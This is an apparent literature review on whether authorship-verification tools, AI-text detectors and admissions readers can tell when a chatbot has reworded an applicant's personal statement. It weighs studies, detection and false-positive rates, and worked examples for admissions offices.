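These results do not measure how often a verifier would catch an applicant who used AI. In Zeng and Nini's test, each imitation was based on a stranger's text, so "different author" was the right answer whether or not AI had been involved. When a chatbot rewords an applicant's own draft, some of the applicant's phrases and sentence patterns are likely to survive, which makes a match more probable. But a match is less likely if the applicant only asks for a more professional draft, because the chatbot has not been asked to sound like them. None of the imitation studies here gave a model both a person's own draft and samples of their earlier writing, as a careful applicant might.

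A different set-up produced much more successful imitations. *Catch Me If You Can?* (Wang, Tripto and colleagues, 2025) tested six models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek-V3, on the writing of 400 ordinary people. Each model received five samples of a person's writing and a summary of another text by that person, and was asked to write a new version of that text in the same style. Two neural verifiers then compared each imitation with the original text. The table shows how often they accepted the imitation as the same person's work. Only four of the models also wrote without samples.

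| Kind of text | Accepted, with five samples | Accepted, with no samples |
|---|---:|---:|
| News | 95–97% | 93–94% |
| Emails | 96–97% | 85–86% |
| Forum posts | 50–66% | 49–57% |
| Blogs | 17–21% | 8–10% |

In the last column, the verifiers accepted about 85% of emails by models that had seen only a summary and none of the person's writing, so shared content must explain much of the verifiers' apparent success. Blogs are the exception, since the verifiers rejected about four in five imitations even though the content matched.

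GPTZero often did not classify these texts as human, even though they passed a verifier. It classified as human fewer than 1% of GPT-4o's imitations of news, forum posts and blogs, and 17% of its emails. It was less successful with Gemini 2.0 Flash, classifying 54% of that model's emails as human.

In *How Well Do LLMs Imitate Human Writing Style?*, Jemama and Kumar (2025) report even more successful imitations, this time of academic essays. When five open models had seen two paragraphs of the target's writing, the verifier accepted 91% to 100% of their texts as the target's own. It accepted under 7% when the models had only a statistical description of the style, and 97% to 100% when they continued an essay from its halfway point.

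That verifier's same-author training examples were the first and last 500 words of single essays, which share a subject as well as a writer. It also relied partly on MiniLM, a language model that mainly represents meaning. When Malik and Awan shuffled the words in their texts, attribution with MiniLM hardly got worse, whereas LUAR's accuracy fell from 71% to 21%. Topic probably explains some of the matches but perhaps not all, because the models also did well when they were given one paragraph and told to write about something else.

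A verifier's false positive rate can also be much higher on writing unlike the essays it was built on. Jemama and Kumar's verifier wrongly rejected 2.5% of genuine pairs from its original collection, but 27% of those from another collection of more conversational essays.

The most recent of these studies, *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?*, tested whether models available in January 2026, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus and Gemini 3 Pro, could imitate 100 online reviewers with unusually consistent styles. It used LUAR to score the results. Most of the models struggled. Gemini 3 Pro seemed to do best, but it copied sentences and phrases from the samples far more than human writers reuse their own. If a chatbot copied from an applicant's old essays this way, n-gram tracing would count the copied phrases as evidence that the applicant wrote the statement.

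### Tests against a student's own earlier work

The remaining experiment resembles what an admissions office might do. In *Human-AI Collaboration or Academic Misconduct?*, Oliveira, Mohoni and colleagues (2025) built a profile of each student from earlier writing and checked whether a new text fitted it. One group of 46 students at the University of Melbourne had written timed answers, averaging 106 words, to questions such as why they had chosen the university. A second group of 20 master's students had written software engineering assignments of about 1,000 words.

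The method was trained only on human writing and compared features such as character sequences, function words and grammatical patterns. Oliveira and colleagues then replaced the other students' texts in the test with GPT-4's answers to the same questions. In another version, they gave GPT-4 a sample of the student's work to imitate.

| Text under test | Short answers rejected | Software assignments rejected |
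|---|---:|---:|
| Another student's work | 62.5% | 68.9% |
| GPT-4's answer | 60.7% | 78.9% |
| GPT-4's imitation of the student | 73.8% | 80.0% |

Asking GPT-4 to imitate the student made its texts easier to reject. GPT-4 copied some of the student's vocabulary and typing errors, but tended to overdo them or add flowery language. Oliveira and colleagues see the results as evidence that the profiles are robust, but the method missed about two in five of the plain short answers that GPT-4 wrote entirely by itself.

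The error that matters to an honest student is the method rejecting their own work. Oliveira and colleagues do not directly report how often this happens, but their overall scores imply rates of roughly 18% for the short answers and 24% for the assignments, assuming the method gave a verdict in nearly every case. If an office used the method on 1,000 short answers, of which GPT-4 had written 200, it would flag about 121 of GPT-4's answers and 144 of the 800 honest ones, so more than half its flags would be wrong.

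These rates come from small groups of students, and a better verifier might improve on them. The most influential features were not always stylistic. In a separate collection of English essays by Swedish students, one was the letter sequence "nur", which the researchers traced to words like "nursing" and to essays about a poem with a nurse in it. The researchers did not test texts that mix a student's writing with AI's. They think their method could measure the proportions of each, but a personal statement with one reworded paragraph would be harder than any case in the table.

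Science News Explores' *Teen's software for spotting AI-generated text just got personal* (2025) describes one way to collect samples that students wrote without AI. Jun Jang, a 16-year-old in Mississippi, built a verifier for schools. Teachers would collect the samples at the start of the year, using a browser that blocks chatbots. Jang reports that the verifier was more accurate than existing software, but the article does not give a false positive rate. To use it in admissions, schools would also have to keep the samples and send them to universities.

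## Experiments on detecting AI editing from the text alone

An AI-text detector needs no earlier writing from the applicant, so an admissions office could run one on every statement it receives. It also tests for AI use more directly than authorship verification does, since a mismatch with schoolwork could come from a tutor's or relative's help. *Overview of PAN 2026* (Bevendorff, Fröbe and colleagues, 2026) describes PAN's AI-detection task, which began in 2024, as the successor to its authorship verification tasks.

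### Detectors that measure predictability

A language model gives every possible next word a probability. Chatbot text tends to consist of words that other language models also give high probabilities. Fast-DetectGPT and Binoculars, both published in 2024, use this tendency to detect AI text without training on labelled examples of it.

Fast-DetectGPT compares the words in a text with those a language model might have put in the same places. Suppose, for simplicity, that a model allows only three words after "which was lower than I":

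| Next word | Probability | Natural logarithm | Difference from average |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| expected | 0.70 | −0.36 | +0.45 |
| thought | 0.20 | −1.61 | −0.81 |
| hoped | 0.10 | −2.30 | −1.50 |

The average logarithm, weighted by probability, is −0.80. The applicant's "expected" is above that average, so it counts slightly towards AI, while "hoped" would have counted more heavily towards a human writer. The detector adds up these differences over the whole text:

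> score = (log-probability of the text − average for the model's own choices) ÷ standard deviation for those choices

A high score suggests AI editing. But people also often choose the likeliest word, as the applicant did here, so a score based on only a few words is weak evidence.

Binoculars uses two related language models, A and B:

> score = how improbable the text is under A ÷ how improbable B's predictions are under A

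Here a low score suggests AI. Dividing one number by the other is meant to correct for subject matter. A passage about a flooded allotment is hard to predict whoever writes it, and that should raise both numbers.

Neither method was designed for a human draft that AI has reworded. The chatbot's version of the allotment paragraph still contains the flood, the grandfather and the pH test, which a model would be unlikely to invent. It also keeps some of the applicant's words. Retained details and wording probably make a rewrite less predictable than text that AI wrote from a bare prompt.

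### Trained classifiers and measures of editing

Other detectors learn from texts labelled "human" or "AI". Developers usually build them by further training a small language model such as RoBERTa. One, RADAR, was trained against a paraphrasing program so that it would still recognise AI text after rewording.

A trained classifier may learn peculiarities of its training texts. *Writerslogic at PAN 2026* (2026), a competing team's report, gives an extreme example from another PAN task. Some cues tied to particular AI models separated the training texts well but never occurred in texts of a different kind.

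A human draft reworded by AI also fits neither the "human" nor the "AI" label. EditLens, a 2026 detector, was instead trained on labels that measure how much a text was edited. To create these labels, its developers had AI edit human texts, measured the cosine distance between the embeddings of each original and its edited version, and sorted the distances into bands. They then trained a model to predict the band from the edited text alone. EditLens gives each text a score from 0 to 1, where a higher score means more AI involvement.

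Bao, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *MIXDETECT*, label individual words instead. Their program first finds stretches of text that the original and the edited version share. Between those stretches, it pairs words of similar meaning without changing their order. Suppose AI changes "which was lower than I expected" to "which was markedly lower than anticipated":

| Word in edited text | What happened | Edited? | Size of edit |
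|---|---|---:|---:|
| which | kept | 0 | – |
| was | kept | 0 | – |
| markedly | inserted | 1 | 1.0 |
| lower | kept | 0 | – |
| than | kept | 0 | – |
| anticipated | replaced "expected" | 1 | 0.2 |

An inserted word always gets the maximum size of 1. The size of a replacement is 1 minus the similarity of the two words in context. This example uses an invented similarity of 0.8, so the size is 0.2. The deleted "I" gets no label because it isn't in the new text. AI has affected two of the six words, a scope of 0.33, and the average size of those edits is 0.6. Multiplying the scope by the average size gives an overall amount of editing of 0.2.

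MixDetect is trained to predict both labels for each word. After training, it receives only the questioned text, so it can't compare that text with the writer's original. It has to estimate whether "markedly" is a word that AI would probably have added. An applicant who likes "markedly" may therefore get a higher score without having used AI.

### The ARB benchmark

Perrone and Romano (2026), in *ARB*, tested whether detectors that recognise AI-generated text also recognise human text that AI has reworded. They took 1,800 human texts of 150 to 500 words, divided equally between BBC news, stories from Reddit and general web pages. Four open models then produced three more versions of each:

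- a new text on the same topic;
- a rewrite of that new text by the same model;
- a rewrite of the human original.

The rewriting prompt required more than a grammar check. The models had to change the wording and sentence structure where possible while preserving the meaning, adding no information and keeping roughly the same length.

Perrone and Romano set each detector's threshold so that it flagged 1% of the human texts. The table shows what share of the other texts it then caught:

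| Detector | AI wrote the text | AI reworded AI's text | AI reworded a human text |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Fast-DetectGPT | 91.2% | 78.3% | 30.8% |
| Binoculars | 93.5% | 83.0% | 15.1% |
| RADAR | 66.8% | 64.6% | 12.2% |

Two older trained classifiers detected under 3% of texts in every column. One of them had an AUC of 0.21 on AI-written text, so it usually rated human text as more machine-like than the AI text.

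A plausible explanation for the drop in the last column is that much of the human wording survived. By one measure of word changes, the models altered about 60% of a human text when rewording it, so roughly two in five words may have stayed in place. When AI reworded its own output, every word came from AI. Length does not explain the drop, because the reworded human texts averaged 227 words and the AI-written ones 237. Perrone and Romano warn that the models also changed their own texts less, by about 35%, so the experiment cannot separate the effects of who wrote the original and how heavily AI rewrote it.

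Fast-DetectGPT's AUC fell from 0.99 on AI-written text to 0.87 on reworded human text. At a 1% false positive rate, it missed more than two-thirds of the rewrites, so an office that read only the 0.87 might overestimate how well the detector worked.

Suppose AI has reworded 200 of 1,000 statements. At ARB's rates, Fast-DetectGPT would catch about 62 of them and wrongly flag 8 of the other 800 applicants. About one flag in nine would be wrong, which is better than most of the verification results on student writing, but it would miss 138 applicants who used AI. The 1% false-positive rate is approximate because each threshold depended on the six highest-scoring texts among 600, and an admissions office would have to set its own threshold using personal statements.

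The models had only 3 to 9 billion parameters, and an applicant would probably use a much larger one. All the detectors were designed for text written entirely by AI or for paraphrases of it. Perrone and Romano say their results should not be extended to detectors trained on reworded human text.

### Detectors trained on edited text

Shan and colleagues tested EditLens, which did have such training. They gave 1,000 human-written texts, including Wikipedia articles, scientific abstracts and Reddit posts, to three open models with up to 120 billion parameters. The models edited each text under 31 instructions, producing more than 270,000 edited texts. One instruction was "Make this sound more formal and school-like", which is close to what the allotment applicant asked for.

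They compared EditLens with a simple classifier that used 14 style features, including vocabulary variety, sentence length, punctuation and readability. The table gives the AUC for each task, using the better of two versions of EditLens.

| Task | 14 style features | EditLens |
|---|---:|---:|
| Human text or AI-generated text | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Human text or AI-edited text | 0.80 | 0.97 |
| AI-edited text or AI-generated text | 0.98 | 0.85 |

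At a 1% false positive rate, the style features detected 17.5% of edited texts and EditLens detected 76.0%. In the earlier example of 1,000 statements, EditLens would detect 152 of the 200 reworded ones and would again wrongly flag 8 of the other 800.

Results may be worse in practice. The editing instructions came from EditLens's own test collection, so they were probably similar to those in its training. These AUCs and detection rates also rely on edited versions of only 20 original documents. EditLens also did well on edited versions of the other 980, but those results include no human texts, so they can't confirm the false positive rate.

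Most of the editing was heavy. In 53% of the edited texts, the models had changed more than 60% of the words, and in only 2% had they changed a fifth or less. EditLens's performance depended strongly on this. Here is how it classified the texts when Shan and colleagues divided its scores into three ranges:

| Words changed by AI | Classified as human | Classified as AI-edited | Classified as AI-generated |
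|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Up to 20% | 58% | 42% | under 1% |
| 20–40% | 14% | 83% | 3% |
| 40–60% | 5% | 78% | 18% |
| 60–80% | 1% | 60% | 39% |
| Over 80% | 3% | 50% | 47% |

A statement with one in five paragraphs reworded would fall in the top row, where EditLens missed more than half. The edits in that row were probably scattered through the text, though, and a rewrite concentrated in one paragraph might be easier or harder to detect.

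As the last column shows, EditLens classified 39% of the texts as AI-generated when AI had changed 60% to 80% of the words, although a person had written every original. An applicant who described a real flood and a real pH test could therefore look like someone who had asked a chatbot to invent a statement. EditLens also classified 40% of the texts edited by Meta's Llama as AI-generated, but only 12% of those edited by OpenAI's GPT-OSS.

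Light editing that a college permits can also raise the score. EditLens put 58% of texts in one of the two AI categories when the editing instruction was only to fix spelling, grammar and punctuation.

### A different trace from generated text

The style features distinguished edited text well from generated text, but much less well from human text. Shan and colleagues trained a classifier to choose among all three, and it mistook 32% of edited texts for human ones and 6% for generated ones. On these measures, an edited text stays fairly close to its original.

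AI-generated texts used a wider vocabulary than human texts and spread their words more evenly. AI editing barely widened the vocabulary. It spread the words more evenly when the model was asked to add detail and less evenly when it was asked to be concise.

Shan and colleagues also report that editing greatly reduced the share of content words, such as nouns and verbs. That finding is best set aside because, in their own breakdown, the share rose or stayed about the same in all eight types of editing.

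EditLens can use clues that the 14 features leave out. For example, "notably" was 27 times as frequent in the edited texts as in the human ones, and "consequently" was 21 times as frequent. Measures of average sentence length or punctuation don't capture such words. Specific words may not remain useful clues, though, because their frequency could change with the next version of a chatbot.

### Why the two studies seem to disagree

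ARB suggests that detectors miss most AI rewriting, but Shan and colleagues' results suggest that a detector can catch most of it. The most likely explanation is that the detectors were built for different purposes. Fast-DetectGPT and Binoculars measure the predictability typical of generated text, while EditLens was trained on thousands of edited human texts.

One of Shan and colleagues' tests supports this explanation. They ran their 14-feature classifier, which they had trained to recognise generated text, on the edited texts. It identified only 9% of the lightly edited texts as AI, and at most 32% of the more heavily edited ones. When they trained a classifier with the same features on edited texts, it caught 68% to 89% of them, but its overall accuracy of 72.5% implies that it also flagged roughly two in five human texts. Training on edits was therefore not enough by itself, and some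 of EditLens's success must also come from the richer information it uses.

Bao and colleagues tested both kinds of detector on the same texts from the EditLens test collection. The detectors had to separate human texts from those AI had edited or generated. EditLens had an F1 score of 0.92 and MixDetect 0.93, compared with 0.56 for Fast-DetectGPT and 0.57 for Binoculars.

Bao and colleagues' comparison probably exaggerates the difference. EditLens and MixDetect had both trained on another part of the same collection. Fast-DetectGPT and Binoculars also scored only 0.60 at picking out fully AI-generated texts, though they caught more than nine in ten such texts in ARB. Their low scores may come partly from the smaller language models that Bao and colleagues used to run them, and partly from the edited texts among those the detectors were supposed to leave unflagged. An office therefore can't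 judge how well a detector will perform from its name alone.

Emails were a better test of how the newer detectors perform on unfamiliar writing. When the detectors labelled texts as human, AI-edited or AI-generated, EditLens's F1 score fell from 0.88 on its own test collection to 0.67 on Enron emails. MixDetect's fell from 0.92 to 0.87. Scores could fall by a similar amount or more on personal statements.

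### Distinguishing AI editing from human editing

Authorship verification cannot easily tell a teacher's corrections from a chatbot's. MixDetect did well on a small test of this problem. Bao and colleagues used 86 argumentative essays, each with a first draft, a second draft revised by a person, and an AI-edited alternative. MixDetect's average score was 0.011 for both human drafts and 0.594 for the AI-edited versions. The AI-edited version scored highest in all 86 cases.

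This is an advantage over a method that measures only distance from someone's usual style. However, 86 essays are too few to establish a false positive rate of 1% or less. The human revisions may also have been less thorough than those of a parent or paid adviser, or than the professional editing that changed detector scores in *Style as a Confound*.

MixDetect might also help find the reworded paragraph in a statement. Its AUC for telling edited words from unchanged ones was 0.885, and averaging over the many words in a paragraph should help. But Bao and colleagues did not report how often the method would wrongly flag a paragraph in a statement written without AI.

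MixDetect's overall score rose as editors asked AI for more changes. In one collection, the average went from 0.085 for the lightest polishing to 0.317 for the heaviest. Asking AI to fix mistakes changed the score only slightly. An admissions office could in principle set a threshold that allowed grammar correction and flagged rewording, which would suit a policy like Caltech's. But the correlation between the score and the requested amount of polishing was only 0.58, so many texts would fall on the wrong side of the threshold. Bao and colleagues say that MixDetect should not be the sole basis for decisions about misconduct.

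### PAN's tests of human-AI collaboration

*Overview of the “Voight-Kampff” Generative AI Authorship Verification Task* (Bevendorff, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a task in PAN's 2025 competition in which software had to classify texts as human or AI. The best of 24 entries wrongly flagged 0.6% of human texts and missed 1.8% of AI texts, averaged over several collections. However, no text in this task was a human draft that AI had reworded.

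A second task had six categories, including fully human text, human text polished by AI, and AI text edited by a person. The test contained 140,756 texts from sources such as student essays, news and peer reviews. The best F1 score was 0.65, compared with 0.48 for a basic RoBERTa classifier.

The same developer, Dominik Macko, won both tasks. This is how the winning system in the second task classified three of the categories:

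| True history of the text | Called human | Called human text polished by AI | Called something else |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Written by a person | 62.7% | 33.4% | 3.9% |
| Written by a person, polished by AI | 6.3% | 85.2% | 8.5% |
| Written by AI, edited by a person | 16.6% | 39.2% | 44.2% |

One entry caught most of the polished texts but labelled 37% of human texts as involving AI. At that rate, it would wrongly flag nearly 300 of 800 applicants who had written their own statements. Another entry recognised 88% of human texts but only 69% of polished ones. The organisers ranked teams by the average share of each category that they identified correctly, so teams had no reason to aim for the very low false positive rate that admissions would require.

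The systems did much worse on some kinds of writing than on others. The winner classified 97% of texts correctly in one collection of peer reviews and 81% in a collection of essays, mostly by Asian learners of English. The collection closest to personal statements came from the organisers' own everyday writing, including application materials, emails and papers. They had GPT-4o polish the drafts, then edited the results by hand for actual use. No system classified more than 48% of these texts correctly, and the winner classified 40%.

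That low figure covers 1,115 texts of many kinds, and Bevendorff and colleagues do not give separate results for the application materials. It also includes mistakes that confuse one kind of AI involvement with another, which might matter less to an admissions office than mistakes about whether AI was involved at all. Even so, it is a reason not to assume that good results on essays and peer reviews will carry over to applications.

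The 2026 edition returned to classifying texts as either human or AI. According to PAN's *Voight-Kampff Generative AI Detection 2026* (2026), the AI texts were essays, news and fiction written by models instructed to imitate a specific human author. On the practice data, a classifier based on word frequencies had an AUC of 0.996, and Binoculars had an AUC of 0.918. An applicant might ask a chatbot for such an imitation, but the task does not cover cases where a chatbot rewords the applicant's own draft.

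### Paraphrased text

Most tests of paraphrasing start with text that AI wrote, and their results vary widely. In ARB, a further rewrite by the same model reduced detection by 10 to 13 percentage points for Fast-DetectGPT and Binoculars but hardly affected RADAR. Perrone and Romano also cite a 2026 benchmark in which every detector kept an AUC above 0.857 after the heaviest rewriting of AI text. In another study they cite, trained classifiers lost about 12 to 13 points of accuracy when ChatGPT's answers had been translated, summarised or paraphrased.

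Deliberate attempts to escape detection had larger effects. RADAR's accuracy fell from 90% to 45% in one experiment that Perrone and Romano describe. In the 2025 PAN competition, the winning system for the human-or-AI task missed 42% of the texts run through a paraphrasing program. The program damaged many of those texts, sometimes turning them into near-random words, and few applicants would want to submit the damaged versions.

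These results are a poor guide to the allotment applicant's case, because a person supplied the content and first wording of the applicant's statement. ARB suggests that this makes detection harder even when nobody is trying to avoid it.

### What these experiments did not test

None of these studies measured error rates on personal statements. These statements combine first-person narrative with formal claims about motivation, and applicants often follow the same advice about structure. That advice might make statements written without AI more predictable, so Fast-DetectGPT and Binoculars could be more likely to flag them. An admissions office could check this by running the detectors on statements it received before ChatGPT was released.

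Another gap is the range of rewriting models tested. ARB and Shan and colleagues used only open models for rewriting. In a small additional test, Shan and colleagues' style features separated human text from AI-generated text with 79% accuracy for GPT-5.4-mini and 82% for Gemini 3 Flash, but that test did not include editing. The PAN collections contained human texts polished by commercial models such as GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, but these models are now old. Newer chatbots may leave fewer or different signs of AI, so a detector's developers would have to keep testing it on text from the models that applicants use.

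Applicants may also edit a chatbot's version by hand before submitting it. Bao and colleagues found that MixDetect's score fell in 97% of cases when professional writers edited AI-generated passages, and in 67% of cases when expert editors revised AI's answers to a range of prompts. The score fell further when the edits were larger. The study did not report how many of the edited texts scored as low as human writing. It also started with AI-generated text, whereas an applicant might restore a few phrases from their own first draft, and such human wording seems to make rewrites hard to detect.

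## Evidence from real applications and admissions readers

Isley and colleagues tested GPTZero on pre-ChatGPT essays from applicants to a competitive US master's programme in public policy. They analysed 7,462 applications to the programme, submitted between 2020 and 2025, each with five required essays. In every cycle, applicants had to attest that they had received no prohibited help with writing or translation, and from 2023 the attestation also ruled out generative AI.

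The 2022 deadline fell on 1 December, the day after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Isley and colleagues therefore assume that applicants wrote essentially all the essays from 2020 to 2022 without AI, and count any flag on those essays as a false positive.

### False flags on essays from before ChatGPT

They ran two commercial detectors, GPTZero and Pangram. Both label a document "AI", "mixed" or "human", and GPTZero adds a confidence level. GPTZero counts a draft fully reworded by AI as "AI". The "mixed" label is for documents that contain both human-written and AI-generated text, so it is the closest these labels come to identifying partial rewriting. An applicant who had AI reword one paragraph in five, for example, should get "mixed".

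The table shows how often each kind of flag appeared. An applicant counts as flagged if at least one essay was.

| What counts as a flag | Applicants, 2020 | Applicants, 2021 | Applicants, 2022 | Single essays, 2020–2022 | Applicants, 2025 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPTZero "AI", high confidence | 0.7% | 0.5% | 1.4% | 0.1–0.3% | 56.1% |
| GPTZero "AI", any confidence | 1.7% | 1.3% | 1.8% | 0.3–0.4% | 60.0% |
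| GPTZero "AI" or "mixed", high confidence | 4.0% | 2.9% | 4.3% | 0.6–1.0% | 71.5% |
| GPTZero "AI" or "mixed", any confidence | 6.4% | 4.7% | 6.8% | 1.0–1.6% | 75.6% |
| Pangram "AI" | 0.2% | 0.4% | 0.5% | 0.0–0.1% | 45.9% |
| Pangram "AI" or "mixed" | 6.3% | 7.2% | 11.9% | 1.4–2.8% | 63.0% |

Pangram's "AI" label wrongly flagged at most 0.5% of applicants in any year before ChatGPT. Counting "mixed" labels as well raised that to between 6.3% and 11.9%. With GPTZero's high-confidence labels, the same change raised the rate from 0.5–1.4% to 2.9–4.3%. Isley and colleagues wanted an average false-positive rate below 1%, so they left "mixed" labels out of their main analysis. The "mixed" label best fits a partial rewrite, but it was too error-prone even for a study that only needed to count AI users and accused nobody.

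UCAS applicants submit one statement each, so the single-essay rates are a better guide for them. At these rates, Pangram would wrongly flag 140 to 280 of every 10,000 unaided statements, counting both of its labels.

Pangram's false flags in 2022 clustered only slightly on the same applicants. It wrongly flagged 2.8% of essays that year. If errors on an applicant's five essays were independent, 13.2% of applicants would have had at least one false flag, and the actual figure was 11.9%. Most false flags therefore fell on different people, so requiring two flagged essays before acting would have removed most of the false flags.

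Some of these flags may not have been errors, since paraphrasing software existed before ChatGPT and a few applicants may have used it. That could help explain why Pangram's rate was highest in 2022, but nobody can check this now.

How an admissions office prepares its files can also affect the results. Isley and colleagues first removed headers, formatting marks and copies of the essay questions so that the detectors would process only the applicant's text. This changed the labels of 1,015 essays (2.7% of the total), 865 of them from AI to non-AI. An office that uploaded the original files could flag applicants because of the question printed at the top of the page.

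GPTZero can look much worse in small tests. For *Can Residency Programs Detect Artificial Intelligence Use in Personal Statements?* (2025), Cumbo, Williams and colleagues ran three detectors in November 2023 on 25 texts, including personal statements for residency, the training that US doctors do after medical school. GPTZero called two of five statements from before ChatGPT "likely a mix", and marked 18 of the 49 sentences in one of them as likely AI. Five statements are far too few to estimate an error rate, and GPTZero has changed since then. But the same version correctly classified all ten extracts from well-known novels, including work by Jane Austen and Stephen King, as human, so novels are a poor test of how often a detector wrongly flags personal statements.

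### AI use since ChatGPT, and the cases detectors miss

In 2025, 56% of applicants to the public policy programme submitted at least one essay that GPTZero confidently labelled "AI", up from 22% in 2023 and 45% in 2024. The 2025 share was 69% among international applicants and 39% among domestic ones. In essays written before ChatGPT, Isley and colleagues found no sign that GPTZero produced more false positives for international applicants, although earlier research had found bias against non-native writers.

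Most of these applicants do not seem to have used AI for every essay. In 2023 and 2024, those with at least one flagged essay averaged 2.3 of them. Many files may therefore mix the applicant's own prose with AI-written text, which makes it risky to use one essay to check another.

Most flags in 2025 were probably right, even counting the "mixed" label, because so many applicants used AI. Out of every 1,000 applicants that year, Pangram labeled 630 "AI" or "mixed" and did not flag the other 370. If its false positive rate was still 11.9% and all 370 wrote without AI, then 420 applicants in total wrote without AI, and Pangram flagged 50 of them by mistake. At most about one in 13 flagged applicants had therefore not used AI. The same calculation for 2023 gives up to one in seven, because fewer applicants used AI. If only 50 in 1,000 applicants had used it, Pangram would have flagged 113 of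 the other 950, and more than two-thirds of its flags would have been wrong.

Isley and colleagues could not measure how many AI users the detectors missed. They could be nearly certain that the early essays were written without AI, because ChatGPT did not yet exist, but they had only the detectors' labels for the later ones. An unflagged later essay might be the applicant's own work or a rewrite the detector missed. Other research has found that detectors rarely miss text that AI wrote entirely, but that is little evidence of how often they miss a statement with one reworded paragraph.

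The two detectors' disagreements suggest that partial use is the harder case. Subtracting the "AI" labels from the combined figures gives the share of essays that each detector called "mixed", at any level of confidence:

| Essays labelled "mixed" | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPTZero | 13.5% | 21.4% | 21.1% |
| Pangram | 20.1% | 22.9% | 11.3% |

Mixed essays became more common between 2023 and 2025 according to GPTZero, but much rarer according to Pangram. The companies may distinguish "mixed" from "AI" essays differently, but that would not help an admissions office decide what to do about an applicant whom only one of them flags.

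Studies of other applicants found less AI use, at least in the first year after ChatGPT's release. Spies, Ratts and Hagemann (2026), in *Estimating the Prevalence of Generative AI Use in Medical School Application Essays*, ran GPTZero on 6,000 essays sent to a US medical school. The share of main essays that GPTZero rated less than 50% likely to be fully human-written rose from 2.7% in the 2021–22 cycle to 12.3% in 2023–24, when the application service's rules said essays must not be the product of AI.

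This measure treats "AI" and "mixed" essays alike, so the 2.7% is best compared with GPTZero's 1.0–1.6% for single essays (first table, fourth row). The two studies used the same company's detector but found different false positive rates, and they also differed in software version, applicants and essay questions. If the 2.7% still applied in 2023–24, up to one in five of the medical school's low-scoring essays had no AI in them.

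Spies and colleagues tested GPTZero on five of their own essays and 104 that chatbots had written outright, and it easily distinguished the two groups. They did not test it on human essays that AI had adjusted, and they acknowledge they do not know how AI proofreading affects the score. They advise against using detection on individual applicants.

Lee, Borchers and colleagues (2026), in *The Digital Divide in Generative AI*, analyzed 81,663 Common App essays from applicants to a selective US engineering school. They had GPT-4o answer the same essay questions, then used its answers and pre-ChatGPT human essays as two reference sets. They estimated where each essay's wording fell between the two sets, on a scale from 0 (purely human) to 1 (purely AI).

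In the 2023–24 cycle, the average score was 0.10 for applicants whose application fee the school had waived because of financial need, and 0.08 for the rest. A good part of these scores may be background error, because the method also produced averages of roughly 0.03 to 0.05 in earlier cycles, when the true figure should have been close to zero. And because GPT-4o wrote the reference essays from scratch, a score of 0.10 does not mean that AI reworded a tenth of someone's draft. Lee and colleagues stress that their scores describe trends across groups and cannot identify individual users.

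A decline in detected AI use is equally hard to interpret. *Trends in Artificial Intelligence Usage in Orthopaedic Surgery Residency Applications* reports that detected AI use in personal statements fell over three cycles from 2022–23 to 2024–25, while in recommendation letters it rose from 5.6% to 17.6%. Applicants may have become more cautious about using AI than their referees, better at using it in ways a detector misses, or both.

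### What applicants report

Applicants can say in a survey what kind of help they got from AI, which a detector can only infer. In a 2024 survey by the research organisation foundry10, which Isley and colleagues cite, 30% of US college applicants reported using generative AI to help write their personal essays. One in five of those users, or about 6% of all applicants, had produced a final draft with it.

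Other surveys also suggest that applicants use AI more often to improve their writing than to replace it. In *Integration of Large Language Models in Personal Statements for Neurosurgical Residency Applications*, about a quarter of respondents reported using AI for tasks such as improving sentences, revising paragraphs or getting style suggestions. *Generative AI in Prehealth Applications* (Chuck, 2026) describes a 2026 survey of how applicants to health professions programmes use AI for essay feedback, interview preparation and researching schools.

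Applicants have a reason to under-report a practice that many programmes forbid, so the true figures could be higher. But the surveys need not conflict with the 56% from the public policy programme, because they cover different applicants and mostly earlier years. Someone who pasted in a complete draft and accepted a complete rewrite might also call that revising, while GPTZero would be working as intended if it labelled the result "AI". The allotment applicant could honestly tick "I used AI to improve my writing" and still be counted in the 56%.

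If revising is the more common use, then most of the tests on admissions readers have studied the less common one.

### Whether admissions readers can tell

Isley and colleagues asked five members of the programme's admissions staff to read 100 essays from 2023 and 2024, all answering the same question. GPTZero had labelled 50 of them "AI" and 50 "human", and the researchers matched the two groups so that the applicants had similar backgrounds. The readers rated each essay on a six-point scale from "very likely human" to "very likely AI". Four finished all 100 and one read 60, which gave 460 ratings.

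The readers' AUC of 0.70, mentioned earlier, has a plausible range of 0.65 to 0.75. Their judgments matched GPTZero's labels for 70% of the essays they placed on the human side of the scale and 68% of those they placed on the AI side. These percentages imply that the readers suspected roughly a third of the essays GPTZero had labelled human and 71% of those it had labelled AI. If such readers judged 1,000 statements, 200 of them reworded by AI, they would correctly suspect about 143 applicants and wrongly suspect about 267.

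Those rates are rough, partly because one reader gave almost every essay the same rating. The other readers probably did better than the group's average. A reader who recognised AI text that GPTZero had missed would also have been counted as wrong.

Experiments with texts of known origin avoid this problem, but their results vary widely. In *Can Artificial Intelligence Fool Residency Selection Committees?*, Lum, Guntupalli and colleagues (2024) gave ChatGPT and Google's Bard 15 real statements by applicants to orthopaedic surgery residencies and asked each chatbot to write 15 new ones. Faculty with experience on selection committees then judged all 45 statements without knowing their origin.

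| Who wrote the statement | Judgments | Correct |
|---|---:|---:|
| A real applicant | 90 | 88% |
| Bard | 90 | 90% |
| ChatGPT | 90 | 44% |

The same readers nearly always recognised statements from one chatbot but missed more than half of those from the other. They also wrongly suspected 12% of the real statements of being AI-written, and did not improve as they read more. An admissions officer who has caught several obvious AI statements may therefore be overconfident, because the convincing ones went undetected.

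Two readers did far better in *Human or Machine?* (Goodman, Lee and colleagues, 2025). They judged a mix of 50 real statements from the 2021–22 admissions cycle of a US physical therapy programme and 50 written by Google's Gemini, and were right 97% and 99% of the time. Spies and colleagues report that readers in *Death of the Personal Statement*, a study of medical school essays, could not tell AI-written essays from human ones. Because the readers and the statements differed, none of these results is a general measure of people's ability to spot AI writing. The first two experiments also used Bard and versions of ChatGPT and Gemini that are now old.

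More importantly, AI wrote the entire statement in all three experiments. The faculty in Lum and colleagues' study felt that the ChatGPT statements lacked personal touches and real-life examples. They rated real applicants' statements higher for personal interests, reasons for choosing the specialty, career goals, originality and how compelling they were, but not clearly higher for grammar, word use or organisation.

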